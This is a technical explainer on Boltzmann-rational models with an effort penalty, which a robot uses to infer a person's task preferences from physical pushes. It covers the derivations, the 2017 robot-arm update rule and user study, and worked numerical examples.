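# Boltzmann-rational models with an effort penalty for interpreting human corrections to robots

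## Treating a push on a robot as evidence of what a person wants

A Boltzmann-rational model with an effort penalty is a formula that lets a robot use a person's push to estimate what that person wants. In the usual example, a robot arm is moving a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table and carries it high above the tabletop. Someone sitting nearby knows that the mug would break if it slipped from that height, so they push the arm down. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) used this example in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* to ask how the robot should respond during the push and after it.

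A person can correct a robot by pushing it during a task to change what it is doing. The robot can simply give way until the push ends, or it can treat the push as information about the task, which requires a model of how people choose their pushes. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people choose noisily but favour pushes that improve the task most for the least physical effort.

### Springing back, or learning

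Older controllers treat a push as a disturbance. Bajcsy's robotics course lecture *Sources of human feedback* describes three of them. The robot can resist the force and hold its course. It can switch to gravity compensation, in which the motors carry only the arm's own weight and the person moves it freely. Or it can use impedance control, which *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes as the most prevalent approach to physical contact between people and robots.

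Under impedance control the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. Its motion obeys

M(q̈ − q̈_R) + B(q̇ − q̇_R) + K(q − q_R) = u_H

Here q is the arm's actual joint positions, q_R is the planned ones, and the dots mark speeds and accelerations. The human input u_H is the torque that the person's push produces at the joints. The engineer picks the inertia M, the damping B and the stiffness K. If the person leans on the arm steadily, the first two terms go to zero, leaving K(q − q_R) = u_H, so the arm settles at a distance u_H/K from its plan. A small K makes the arm feel soft. When the person lets go, u_H drops to zero and the spring pulls the arm back to the plan, which still holds the mug too high. The person therefore has to keep pressing until the task is over to keep the mug low.

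This is a safe way to handle contact, and it makes sense for accidental pushes, but Losey and colleagues argue that pushes are often deliberate. The robot chose its planned path as the best one under some objective, so a deliberate push is evidence that the objective may be wrong. A robot that learns from the push revises the objective, plans a new path for the rest of the task and follows it with the same spring and damper.

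### The general model

The robot needs a numerical objective in order to revise it. A feature φ is a measurable aspect of the task, such as the mug's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. The weights θ are numbers that express how much the person cares about each feature and in which direction, so someone who wants the mug low has a negative weight on height. A trajectory ξ is the robot's path over time, and Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values summed along it. The task reward is θ·Φ(ξ), the sum of each feature total times its weight. The robot plans the trajectory ξ_R that maximises this reward under its current estimate of θ. The person who pushes the robot has a different trajectory, ξ_H, in mind.

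The person knows θ and the robot does not. So the robot keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after a push:

P(θ | u_H) ∝ P(u_H | θ) · P(θ)

P(θ) is the belief before the push. P(u_H | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of this particular push from a person whose weights were θ. Everything the robot assumes about human behaviour sits in the likelihood, and the model's proposal for it is

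P(u_H | θ) ∝ exp(β[θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖u_H‖²])

The expression in square brackets is the net value of the push to the person. The first term, θ·Φ(ξ_H), is the task reward of the trajectory the push is meant to produce. (A push lasts a moment and a trajectory covers the whole movement, so the robot also needs a rule for deriving the trajectory from the push; Bajcsy and colleagues supplied one in 2017.) The second term, the effort penalty, grows with the square of the push, so pushing twice as hard quadruples the penalty. The effort weight λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task reward.

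The β outside the brackets is the rationality coefficient. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that the person acts at random when β is 0 and perfectly when β is infinite. At values in between, better pushes are more likely, but worse ones still happen. Because the model uses an exponential, the difference in value between two pushes determines the ratio of their probabilities. When β is 1, a push worth 1 more than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely.

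The sign ∝ hides a division. To turn the exponentials into probabilities, the robot divides by their total over every push that the person could have made:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β[θ·Φ(ξ̃_H) − λ‖ũ_H‖²]) dũ_H

where the tildes mark the pushes the person might have chosen instead. This is the normaliser, and the set of pushes it runs over is the choice set. The normaliser differs from one θ to the next, so the robot cannot drop it when it compares candidates.

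The probabilities depend only on the products βθ and βλ, so doubling β while halving both θ and λ leaves them unchanged. The 2017 and 2021 papers omit β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Setting β = 0 describes the robot that springs back. Losey and colleagues point out that treating pushes as random disturbances means giving every push the same probability whatever the person wants. Bayes' rule then leaves the robot's belief unchanged.

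### Why effort counts against a push

The effort penalty represents the person's wish for the robot to do the job properly without help, so the best outcome is one in which nobody has to touch the arm. A robot rewarded only for task success might accept having a person steer it through every movement. Losey and colleagues note that ‖u_H‖² could be treated as another feature, with λ as its weight, but they keep it separate to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

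The penalty explains why a person who cares a lot may still push only a little. Without it, the robot would expect someone who wanted the mug lower to push until more pushing could not improve the task, and would take a light touch as a sign that the person did not care much. The penalty also keeps the integral for Z(θ) finite. Losey and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so the task reward of a trajectory of fixed length is bounded. If pushes could be any size and carried no penalty, the integral would be infinite and the formula would not give probabilities.

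### Three options, worked through

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to the person wanting the mug lower and not wanting it lower. The person can leave the arm alone, push it gently or push it hard, with effort penalties of 0, 0.5 and 2. (These penalties fit a hard push with twice the force of a gentle one and λ = 0.5.) The three options change how well the task goes by 0, 2 and 3 if the person wants the mug lower, and by 0, −1 and −2 if not.

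This example uses β = 1. If the person wants the mug lower, the gentle push has a net value of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the hard push 3 − 2 = 1, and no push 0. The exponentials are 4.48, 2.72 and 1 and add up to 8.20, so the gentle push has probability 4.48/8.20, or 0.55. If the person does not want it lower, the net values are −1.5, −4 and 0, the exponentials add up to 1.24, and the gentle push has probability 0.18. A robot that detects a gentle push therefore raises the probability it assigns to the person wanting the mug lower from 0.5 to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.18), about 0.75.

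| What the person does | Probability if they want it lower | Probability if they do not | Robot's belief afterwards in "wants it lower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Gentle push | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Hard push | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The hard push is stronger evidence that the person wants the mug lower, even though someone who wants that is more likely to push gently. The robot's belief shifts according to the ratio between the two columns, and someone content with the mug's height would be very unlikely to push hard. The effort penalty for a hard push is 2 under both hypotheses, so it cancels from the ratio, leaving the difference in task gain (3 against −2) and the two normalisers. The ratio for the hard push is e⁵ divided by 8.20/1.24, or about 22 to 1; for the gentle push it is e³ divided by the same number, or about 3 to 1. Effort affects the inference only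 through the normalisers, which account for what the person might have done instead. A robot that approximates or skips the normaliser may therefore lose the effect of effort altogether.

Leaving the arm alone is also evidence of what the person wants, and in the first row it lowers the robot's belief to 0.13. That figure depends on the assumption that stepping in takes no effort beyond the force itself. If getting involved at all takes some fixed effort, not intervening is weaker evidence.

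If β is 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the person is much closer to choosing at random. The probabilities of a gentle push under the two hypotheses are then 0.38 and 0.34, and the belief rises to just 0.53. Even a hard push raises it only to 0.63. If each push counts as independent evidence, it would take ten gentle pushes at β = 0.2 to raise the belief as far as one does at β = 1. How much the robot infers from the same push therefore depends heavily on the value of β that someone chose for it.

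### Where the pieces came from

The choice rule is much older than its use on robots. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed it as a theory of choice: each option has some positive strength, and a person picks it with probability equal to its share of the total strength. Write the strengths as exponentials and the result is the formula above. McFadden (1978), in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, credits the model to Luce and reaches it by another road, one that economists call random utility. The utility of option i is U_i = V_i + ε_i, where V_i is the part an observer can calculate and ε_i collects whatever the observer cannot see. The person always takes the option with the highest U. Suppose the ε_i are independent and each follows the extreme value distribution, under which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that option i comes out on top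 is then

P(i) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) Σ_j e^(V_j − V_i)) dx = e^(V_i) / Σ_j e^(V_j)

Dividing the noise by β has the same effect as multiplying each V by β. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on work in psychology by Thurstone and Marschak as well as Luce.

McFadden's house buyer makes no mistakes, and the choices look random only because the observer doesn't know everything the buyer cares about. Roboticists mostly use the same formula to describe human error, with β as a measure of how far people fall short of the best choice. The formula is consistent with both readings, but the difference matters for a robot because erratic pushes may come from a clumsy person, or from a careful one who cares about something missing from the robot's list of features. McFadden also warned that the formula becomes implausible when options share unobserved attributes.

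Cognitive scientists adopted the rule to explain how people understand one another. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed that an observer imagines how a roughly rational agent would plan for each possible goal, then uses the agent's movements to infer the goal. In their model, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected value, and each step has a cost proportional to its length. The idea of weighing goals against costs therefore predates its use in robotics. Liu and Spelke (2017) write that researchers have long proposed, as a principle of intuitive psychology, that people assume agents maximise rewards and minimise costs, and they cite evidence that children reason this way by the age of five.

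Baker and colleagues tested their models by having sixteen participants watch short animations of "aliens" moving among obstacles and rate which of three marked goals each alien was heading for. The simplest model gave the alien one fixed goal and attributed every detour to noise. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.83 at best, while a model in which the alien could change its goal along the way reached 0.98. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where participants looked back at a complete path and judged what the alien had wanted earlier on. At β = 0.25, the correlations were 0.60 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. The fixed-goal model is the most similar to the robot's likelihood, which also has one constant θ and treats the remaining variation as noise controlled by β. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009),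 a longer account of this work, added a third experiment on predicting an agent's next actions. All of these experiments measure how observers interpret a moving figure. They are good evidence that people see others as noisily rational, but much weaker evidence that people act that way, which is what a robot has to assume.

The other line runs through inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour; if all the weights are zero, for instance, every behaviour is optimal. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) therefore computed a probability for each reward function instead of a single answer. They treated an expert's actions as evidence and gave each action a likelihood proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward the expert can expect after that action.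 The parameter α, which is the same as β, expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They chose the exponential for practical reasons, writing that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with".

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave a more principled reason in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an observer knows only the average feature totals of the paths that a person takes. Many probability distributions over paths have those averages. Under the maximum-entropy principle, the observer chooses the most spread-out of these, since any other assumes preferences the observer has no evidence for. The observer finds it by maximising −Σ P ln P while holding the averages fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln P(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) + constant, so P(ξ) is proportional to exp(θ·Φ(ξ)), and the weights are the multipliers that enforce the averages.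 If squared effort is one of the features, its multiplier is −λ and the result is the full exponent of the general model.

Ziebart and colleagues also showed that predictions depend on whether a model treats the person as choosing one action at a time or a whole route. In one example, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves at the first fork, and the other two share a road before they split. A model that applies the exponential rule at each fork, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while a model that applies it to whole routes gives each a third. Bajcsy and colleagues cite both traditions for their likelihood, Ziebart's paper for maximum entropy and the 2007 paper by Baker and colleagues for the Boltzmann form. They begin with single actions and then move to whole trajectories, largely because trajectories are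 quicker to compute with.

### An assumption about people

The model has several advantages. Apart from the weights, it has only two parameters to set, λ and β, and both have a plain meaning. It also treats evidence as a matter of degree. In the three-option example, a robot that assumed perfect choice would become certain after one gentle push that the person wants the mug lower. If that push was an accidental nudge, no later behaviour could correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. With a finite β, the other hypotheses keep some probability, so a few more observations can correct it.

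There is also some evidence from behaviour, though it comes from car drivers. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 held-out trips. On average, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the fork-by-fork model and 72.4% for the fastest route. The exponential rule over whole routes therefore predicted what people did modestly better than its rivals in that test. But a taxi driver chooses from a known road network on familiar streets, while a person who reaches for a moving arm with seven joints has only a second or two and no comparable knowledge of the alternatives.

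The maximum-entropy argument can't close that gap. It gives the distribution an observer should assume when they know only certain averages, but it doesn't show that people behave that way. Once the observer knows more, for example that people who press an arm down also tend to twist it, the plain exponential is no longer the maximum-entropy distribution. The Boltzmann model also treats mistakes as separate slips, each less likely the more it reduces reward. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) objects that this leaves out higher-level mistakes, such as a mistaken goal or plan. Suppose a person misjudges where the arm is heading and firmly pushes it the wrong way five times in a row. All five pushes come from one error, but a robot that multiplies their likelihoods as though they were independent counts that error five times and becomes very confident in a false conclusion.

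Experiments can test objections like these because the formula predicts how often people will push and how hard. With the numbers used above, people who want the mug lower should push gently about 1.6 times as often as they push hard, and should leave the arm alone about one time in eight. An experimenter who tells participants which path to aim for already knows θ, and can compare the participants' actual pushes with the formula's predictions.

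## A robot arm carrying a cup: the first full model, 2017

Before 2017, most robots that learned from corrections did so between attempts: a person fixed part of the path, and the arm did better the next time it ran the task. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the arm to improve during the same movement, while it was still carrying the cup. Losey and colleagues expanded the model in 2021 with a fuller derivation, simulations and a second user study. Both papers define the best possible response to a push, which takes far too long to compute, and then simplify it until it runs while the person is still holding the arm. The simplified rule that runs on the robot leaves out the effort penalty included in the original definition.

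### The ideal response

The state x of the arm consists of the positions and velocities of its joints, and u_R is the torque from its motors. The person's torque adds to the motors' torque, so the arm moves according to ẋ = f(x, u_R + u_H). At each moment the reward is

r(x, u_R, u_H; θ) = θ·φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

which is the task reward for that moment minus the effort penalty. The robot should collect as much of this reward as possible over the whole task. Its designers give it the list of features but not the weights θ.

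If the robot knew θ, it would face an ordinary planning problem, called a Markov decision process (MDP), and nobody would need to push it. Because θ is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A robot in a POMDP holds a belief about the hidden part, updates it with each observation (here, each push from the person), and picks the actions that do best on average under that belief. Some actions may be worth taking only for the information they provide.

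A push gives the robot information, as a camera image does, but it also moves the arm and lowers the reward. A robot that solved the POMDP exactly would predict the person's future pushes and plan around them, and if λ were small it might let the person do some of the steering. Bajcsy and colleagues did not want that, so their robot treats pushes only as information. The person could also be planning around the robot, and Losey and colleagues note that the problem in its most general form is a game between the two. The model avoids this game by assuming that the person knows what the robot is about to do and does not reason about how it will react to the push, an assumption Bobu and colleagues later spelled out.

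To learn from a push, the robot needs a likelihood. The one in the 2017 paper uses long-run value:

P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) = exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_R + ũ_H; θ)) dũ_H

Q is the total reward from now until the end of the task if the person pushes this way now and the robot behaves perfectly afterwards. Perfect behaviour requires knowing θ, so the formula, taken literally, describes a person who expects the robot to know θ one time step later. This is odd, because such a person has no reason to teach the robot anything and would push only for the effect on the arm during that time step. The notation also leaves no clear place for the effort penalty, because Q depends on the two torques only through their sum, while the penalty depends on the person's torque alone. To match the reward above, Q has to include a separate −λ‖u_H‖² for the current push.

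This likelihood is far too slow to compute during a movement, when a robot that someone is pushing needs an answer within milliseconds or, at most, seconds. Finding Q for a single θ means solving a planning problem over every state the arm might reach. The integral requires Q for every push the person might have made, and Bayes' rule requires repeating the whole calculation for every candidate θ. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, note that the computation required for an exact normaliser grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. An arm contributes two dimensions per joint, and each feature weight adds another, so a seven-joint arm with two features has sixteen. Losey and colleagues cite a 2017 solver that could not find an exact answer within a second on a toy problem with four dimensions.

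### Planning as if alone

The researchers began by separating acting from learning. They had the robot plan as if the true θ would become visible at the next time step. The value of a motor torque is then an average over the robot's belief b:

Q(x, u_R, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_R; θ) dθ

This approximation, called QMDP, computes the torque's value for each θ as if that θ were known to be true, then averages these values, weighted by the probability of each θ. It assumes that θ will be known after the next step, so the robot has no reason to act just to learn about θ. It will never, for instance, slow down near a laptop to give the person a chance to object. The robot also plans as though nobody else will touch the arm, so it does not rely on the person to steer.

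When the robot plans as though it were alone, it expects no pushes, so u_H and the effort penalty are both zero on every path it compares. λ therefore has no effect on the plan and can affect only how the robot learns.

The second simplification is that the robot keeps a single best estimate θ̂ instead of tracking the probability of every θ. This maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of weights with the highest probability given the pushes so far. A robot that gives one set of weights a probability of 51% and another 49% will then act as if it were certain of the first. Bobu and colleagues objected in 2020 that even the most likely estimate may not be very likely, and argued that robots should keep track of their uncertainty.

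Finally, the robot plans a trajectory, or single path, instead of a policy that specifies what to do in every state the arm could reach. An optimiser finds the best path ξ_R for the current θ̂, the arm follows it under impedance control, and the robot plans again whenever θ̂ changes. Losey and colleagues always have it replan from the start of the task instead of from the arm's current position, so that the person can feel where the robot plans to go and tell whether it still needs correcting. If each new plan began wherever the person had just pushed the arm, the arm would always be on its planned path and its virtual spring would never push back.

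### From a push to a path

The robot still needs a likelihood it can compute. Bajcsy and colleagues got one by treating the push as a sign of a whole trajectory the person has in mind. They found that trajectory with a method from Losey and O'Malley's *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). Losey and O'Malley wanted a push to bend the next stretch of the robot's planned path, after which the arm would rejoin its original plan. They were not trying to learn anyone's preferences.

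A push could bend a path in infinitely many ways. Losey and O'Malley chose the one that best balanced moving in the direction of the push with keeping the change smooth. They measured smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because low-jerk curves describe human reaching movements well. They also fixed both ends of the bent stretch so that the person would not feel a jolt.

The 2017 learning model has a simpler version of this trade-off. In the reward convention, the intended trajectory ξ_H is the ξ that maximises

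U_H·(ξ − ξ_R) − (1/2μ)(ξ − ξ_R)ᵀA(ξ − ξ_R)

U_H is a list with one entry per moment of the trajectory; it holds the push at the current moment and zeros everywhere else. The first term rewards paths that go the way the person pushed, and the second penalises distance from the robot's plan. Setting the derivative to zero gives A(ξ − ξ_R) = μU_H, and therefore

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. If A is the identity matrix, only the waypoint under the person's hand moves, leaving a spike in the path. If A penalises differences between neighbouring waypoints, the neighbours move too. The idea of choosing A to suit the task comes from *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (Dragan, Muelling and colleagues, 2015), which used it to adapt demonstrated movements to new end points. Bajcsy and colleagues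 used a matrix based on acceleration, and the 2021 paper used one based on velocity.

For a path with five waypoints and fixed ends, the velocity-based matrix A for the middle three has 2s on its diagonal and −1s beside them. If someone presses down at the central waypoint and μ times the push is 0.2 metres, multiplying by A⁻¹ lowers the three waypoints by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 metres, so the path sags like a rope with a weight at its centre. The same push at the first of the three lowers them by 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 metres.

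Losey and O'Malley tested their original method on ten people holding the handle of a wrist exoskeleton. The robot moved a cursor around a circle on a screen, and the participants had to steer it past two obstacles that the robot did not know about. Under plain impedance control, they applied an average torque of 4.64 newton-metres and were pushing 57.9% of the time. When pushes also bent the planned path, those figures fell to 2.25 newton-metres and 20.8%. The cursor also moved more smoothly, while tracking errors and collisions rose slightly, but not significantly. Losey and O'Malley did not ask participants which path they had in mind, though, and the learning model needs ξ_H to be a reasonable guess at that path. The guess could be wrong if, for example, someone presses the mug down at one point but wants it lower all the way to the table.

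### Where the effort term drops out

With an intended trajectory in hand, the robot no longer needs Q. It can use the general model with β = 1, plus one further approximation:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖u_H‖²) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The second step replaces the size of the push with the size of the bend. Pushing twice as hard bends the path twice as far, so both squares quadruple. But the two are different quantities, and λ has different units in the two expressions. The ratio between the squares also depends on when the push comes. In the five-waypoint example, the squared distance is 0.06 for the push at the centre and 0.035 for the equally hard push near the start, so the new penalty is about 1.7 times as large for the central push.

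The normaliser is now an integral over every trajectory that the person could have intended. The researchers estimated it with Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic curve around one point and then uses the known formula for the area under a bell curve. The point they chose was ξ_R, the robot's own plan. Near ξ_R the exponent is approximately

θ·Φ(ξ_R) + g·d + ½dᵀHd

where d = ξ − ξ_R is the deviation from the plan, g is the slope of the task reward θ·Φ at ξ_R, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole exponent. The distance penalty is zero at ξ_R and flat there, so it adds nothing to the first two terms, but it does add −2λ to each diagonal entry of H. If H describes a peak, the integral has an exact solution, and dividing by it gives

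P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) × exp(½gᵀH⁻¹g) · √|−H| / (2π)^(n/2)

where n is the number of coordinates in a trajectory. The 2017 and 2021 papers keep the part before the multiplication sign and leave out the rest. Levine and Koltun, who applied Laplace's method to complete demonstrations, kept all of it. (They also expanded around the path that the person demonstrated, since there was no robot plan to expand around.) Their extra factors favour rewards under which the observed path sits near the top of a steep peak.

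The omitted part matters because it varies with θ. At the robot's current estimate of θ, ξ_R is the best path, so the slope g is zero if the path is free to move. For the other values of θ, which the robot is comparing, g is generally not zero. H also changes with θ, and it contains λ.

The rest of the derivation is short. The robot starts from an initial estimate θ̂₀ and a bell-shaped prior around it with variance α. If corrections are independent of one another given θ (an assumption that Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, dropped), their log-likelihoods add up. The best estimate is then the θ that maximises

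Σ { θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² } − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖²/(2α)

where the sum runs over every time step at which the person has pushed. This is the line where the effort term cancels. Once the robot has observed the push, λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² is a fixed number that does not contain θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero. Setting the derivative of everything else to zero gives

Σ [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − (θ − θ̂₀)/α = 0

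and solving this one time step at a time gives the update rule:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The cancellation is algebraically correct. The approximation removes the effect of effort one step earlier, when it drops the only factor that contains both λ and θ. The size of the resulting error depends on the task.

The rule raises the weight on features that the intended path has more of than the robot's path, and lowers the weight on features it has less of. Without the prior there would be no best estimate, because the simplified log-likelihood is linear in θ and rises without limit in the direction of the correction. The prior limits how far the estimate moves, so its width, α, acts as the learning rate.

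The table continues the five-waypoint example, with height as the only feature, a starting weight of 0 and α = 0.5.

| Downward push | Change in total height (m) | Effort term | New weight on height |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre | −0.4 | 0.06λ | −0.20 |
| Near the start, equally hard | −0.3 | 0.035λ | −0.15 |
| At the centre, twice as hard | −0.8 | 0.24λ | −0.40 |

The last column would be the same for any value of λ. Force still matters, because a harder push bends the path further and so changes the weight more. But μ and α now control how much the robot infers from a hard push, and neither represents how much people dislike pushing.

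### Two older rules with the same form

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) had already reached almost the same update from different assumptions. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, they taught two-armed robots to do household chores and pack groceries. In their method, called coactive learning, the robot proposes a trajectory and the user responds with a slightly better one, for example by picking a lower-ranked option on a screen or by moving one waypoint of the arm by hand. The robot then adds the features of the improved trajectory to its weights and subtracts those of its own. Losey and colleagues note that their rule matches coactive learning if ξ_H is ξ_R with one waypoint moved, which is what the deformation formula produces when A is the identity matrix.

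Jain and colleagues bounded the robot's error without using a Boltzmann model or an effort penalty. They assumed that the user's score is a weighted sum of features, and that each response closes, on average, at least some fraction a of the gap between the robot's trajectory and the best one. The robot's average shortfall after T rounds is then at most of order 1/(a√T), plus a term for responses that fall short of the assumption. This is reassuring for the update rule because it holds even if people's pushes follow no exponential formula. It is less useful for a robot in the middle of a single movement, because halving the 1/(a√T) term takes four times as many rounds and the mug reaches the table in seconds.

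*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) starts from complete demonstrations, such as a route that an expert draws across a map for an outdoor vehicle. It looks for weights under which the expert's route beats every alternative by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the expert's route. At each step, the algorithm finds the strongest rival route, then moves the weights towards the features of the expert's route and away from the rival's. Replacing the expert's route with ξ_H and dropping both the margin and the term that keeps the weights small gives the 2017 rule.

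Maximum margin planning treats the person's example as the best possible path, whereas coactive learning treats it only as an improvement. When Jain and colleagues gave both methods the same imperfect feedback, the margin method ranked trajectories clearly worse. They attributed this to its accumulating contradictory examples and treating each as optimal. The result favours interpreting a push as a correction towards a better path, not as a demonstration of the best one. It also means that a robot running the 2017 rule could work well even if the assumptions about noisy choice and effort were wrong.

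### What the simplifications cost

In 2021 Losey and colleagues compared the fast rule with a fuller solution in a simulation small enough to run both. The robot was a point moving in a plane with a cup of coffee, and the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. The fuller solution kept a complete belief over two possible values, θ = 0 and θ = 1, and gave the true value, θ = 1, a starting probability of 0.1. The comparison used regret, the amount of task reward that the robot's path loses compared with the path the person wanted. When the simulated person chose pushes according to the Q-based likelihood, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast rule, which is about 13% higher.

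The result was similar when the simulated person ignored the likelihood and guided the arm back whenever it strayed too far. The fuller solution learned faster and needed a correction at one fewer time step. Both methods did much better than impedance control, and Losey and colleagues call the difference between the two negligible in comparison.

The simulation does not capture everything the robot loses by approximating. The fuller solution, QMDP with a complete belief, also assumes that θ is about to become visible, so the comparison cannot show what a robot loses by never seeking information. The researchers also chose α so that the two methods would agree after the first correction, but designers have no fuller solution to tune against in a real kitchen. The simulation had only one unknown weight, so the robot could not confuse one preference with another, a problem that led the researchers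 to try updating one feature at a time.

Another simulation compared learning weights with simply adopting the bent path as the new plan. The simulated person wanted the coffee kept away from a laptop. Bending changed only the part of the path near each push, so the person had to keep correcting the robot. The learning robot replanned the whole path and avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. A learned weight also applies where nobody has pushed yet, so a robot that learns to stay low over one table will stay low over the next.

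Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, concluded that the 2017 method was practical only for simple tasks with a few features, because planning a new optimal path in more complex settings took more than a second. They proposed a rule that changes the path directly, in under a millisecond, by assuming that people push in proportion to the error they want to fix. The rule needs no normaliser because it doesn't assume that a person weighs one possible push against another.

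### Ten people and a seven-joint arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tried the 2017 method on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. Their ten participants, five men and five women aged 18 to 34, came from the University of California, Berkeley. All had technical backgrounds, but none had used the robot before. The arm carried a cup from one place to another in about fifteen seconds. In each of three tasks it started with a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, carry it too high above the table, or take it over a laptop.

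Each participant did every task twice with a robot that learned and twice with one that used only impedance control. Some participants used the learning robot first, and others used it second. The learning robot used only two features, its velocity and the feature the task was about, so it had a single weight to learn.

The learning robot did better on all three objective measures (p < 0.0001 for each). Participants used less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time touching the arm (F(1,116) = 75.52). Task cost, the distance between the feature's value on the arm's actual path and its value on the ideal one, was also lower (F(1,116) = 21.85).

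An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the scatter inside them, so these numbers indicate a consistent effect but don't measure its size. Ten people doing three tasks twice with two robots makes 120 trials, and subtracting the four quantities that a two-factor analysis estimates leaves 116, the second number in the brackets. This suggests that the analysis counted every trial as separate evidence, although each person supplied twelve. The true p-values are therefore probably less extreme, but a difference this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

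The survey analysis did treat each person as one unit, and the gaps there were also wide. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | <0.0001 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | <0.0001 |
| Collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | <0.0001 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |

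Learning did not make the robot more predictable. Participants' answers to a second question, about whether its responses were surprising, did not differ significantly either (p = 0.37). One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. This fits the update rule, because a large push can change the weights enough for the planner to switch to a quite different path. People using impedance control improved marginally on their second attempt, but people using the learning robot did not, possibly because a robot that always springs back is easier to get used to.

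Impedance control was a weak baseline in these tasks because it always returns the robot to the wrong path. Any robot that learned roughly the right weight from the first few pushes should have outperformed it. The study did not test a robot that learned by a different rule, so it supports learning from pushes in general more than this particular derivation.

The experiment also cannot show whether people minimise effort. The researchers could not see participants' private preferences, so they chose the objective themselves. Before each task, they showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and told them to achieve the desired behaviour with as little physical intervention as possible. Giving everyone the same known target was a sensible way to measure performance, but participants who pushed sparingly may have been following the instructions.

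The results do not help to choose a value for λ. The robot ran the update rule, which does not contain λ, so it would have behaved the same whether the researchers thought pushing was almost effortless or extremely tiring. They measured effort by adding up the absolute torques over time, whereas the model squares the torques. Under the squared penalty, one hard shove counts as more effort than several gentle pushes with the same total torque, while the study's measure treats the two as equal. To test the penalty, an experimenter would have to let people decide when the path was good enough, make the arm stiffer for some of them, and see whether those people settled for a worse path.

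## One push read with the wrong effort weight

The 2017 experiment did not test the effort weight λ, but a case simple enough to solve by hand shows what λ does and how large a robot's error is when it assumes the wrong value. The examples apply the model to invented numbers.

### How far does the person want the cup moved?

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup past a laptop, and the person wants the cup to pass D centimetres further away. They push the arm sideways by d centimetres. Let the value of that push to them be

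−(k/2)(d − D)² − λd²

The first term is the task reward, which is highest when the push takes the cup all the way to D. The number k sets how much the person minds a miss. The second term is the effort penalty, with displacement standing in for force as in the 2017 model. Each extra centimetre gains k(D − d) and costs 2λd, so the best push, which is also the most likely one under the Boltzmann model, is the point where the two are equal:

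d = kD/(k + 2λ)

The robot sees d and wants D, so it runs the formula backwards: D = d(1 + 2λ/k).

With k = 10 and λ = 5, a person who wants the cup 20 cm away pushes it 10 cm. They stop halfway because pushing further would take more effort than it is worth to them. A robot with the right λ doubles the push and infers 20 cm. A robot that assumes λ = 0 ignores effort and infers 10 cm, the distance the person pushed. A robot that assumes λ = 15 infers 40 cm.

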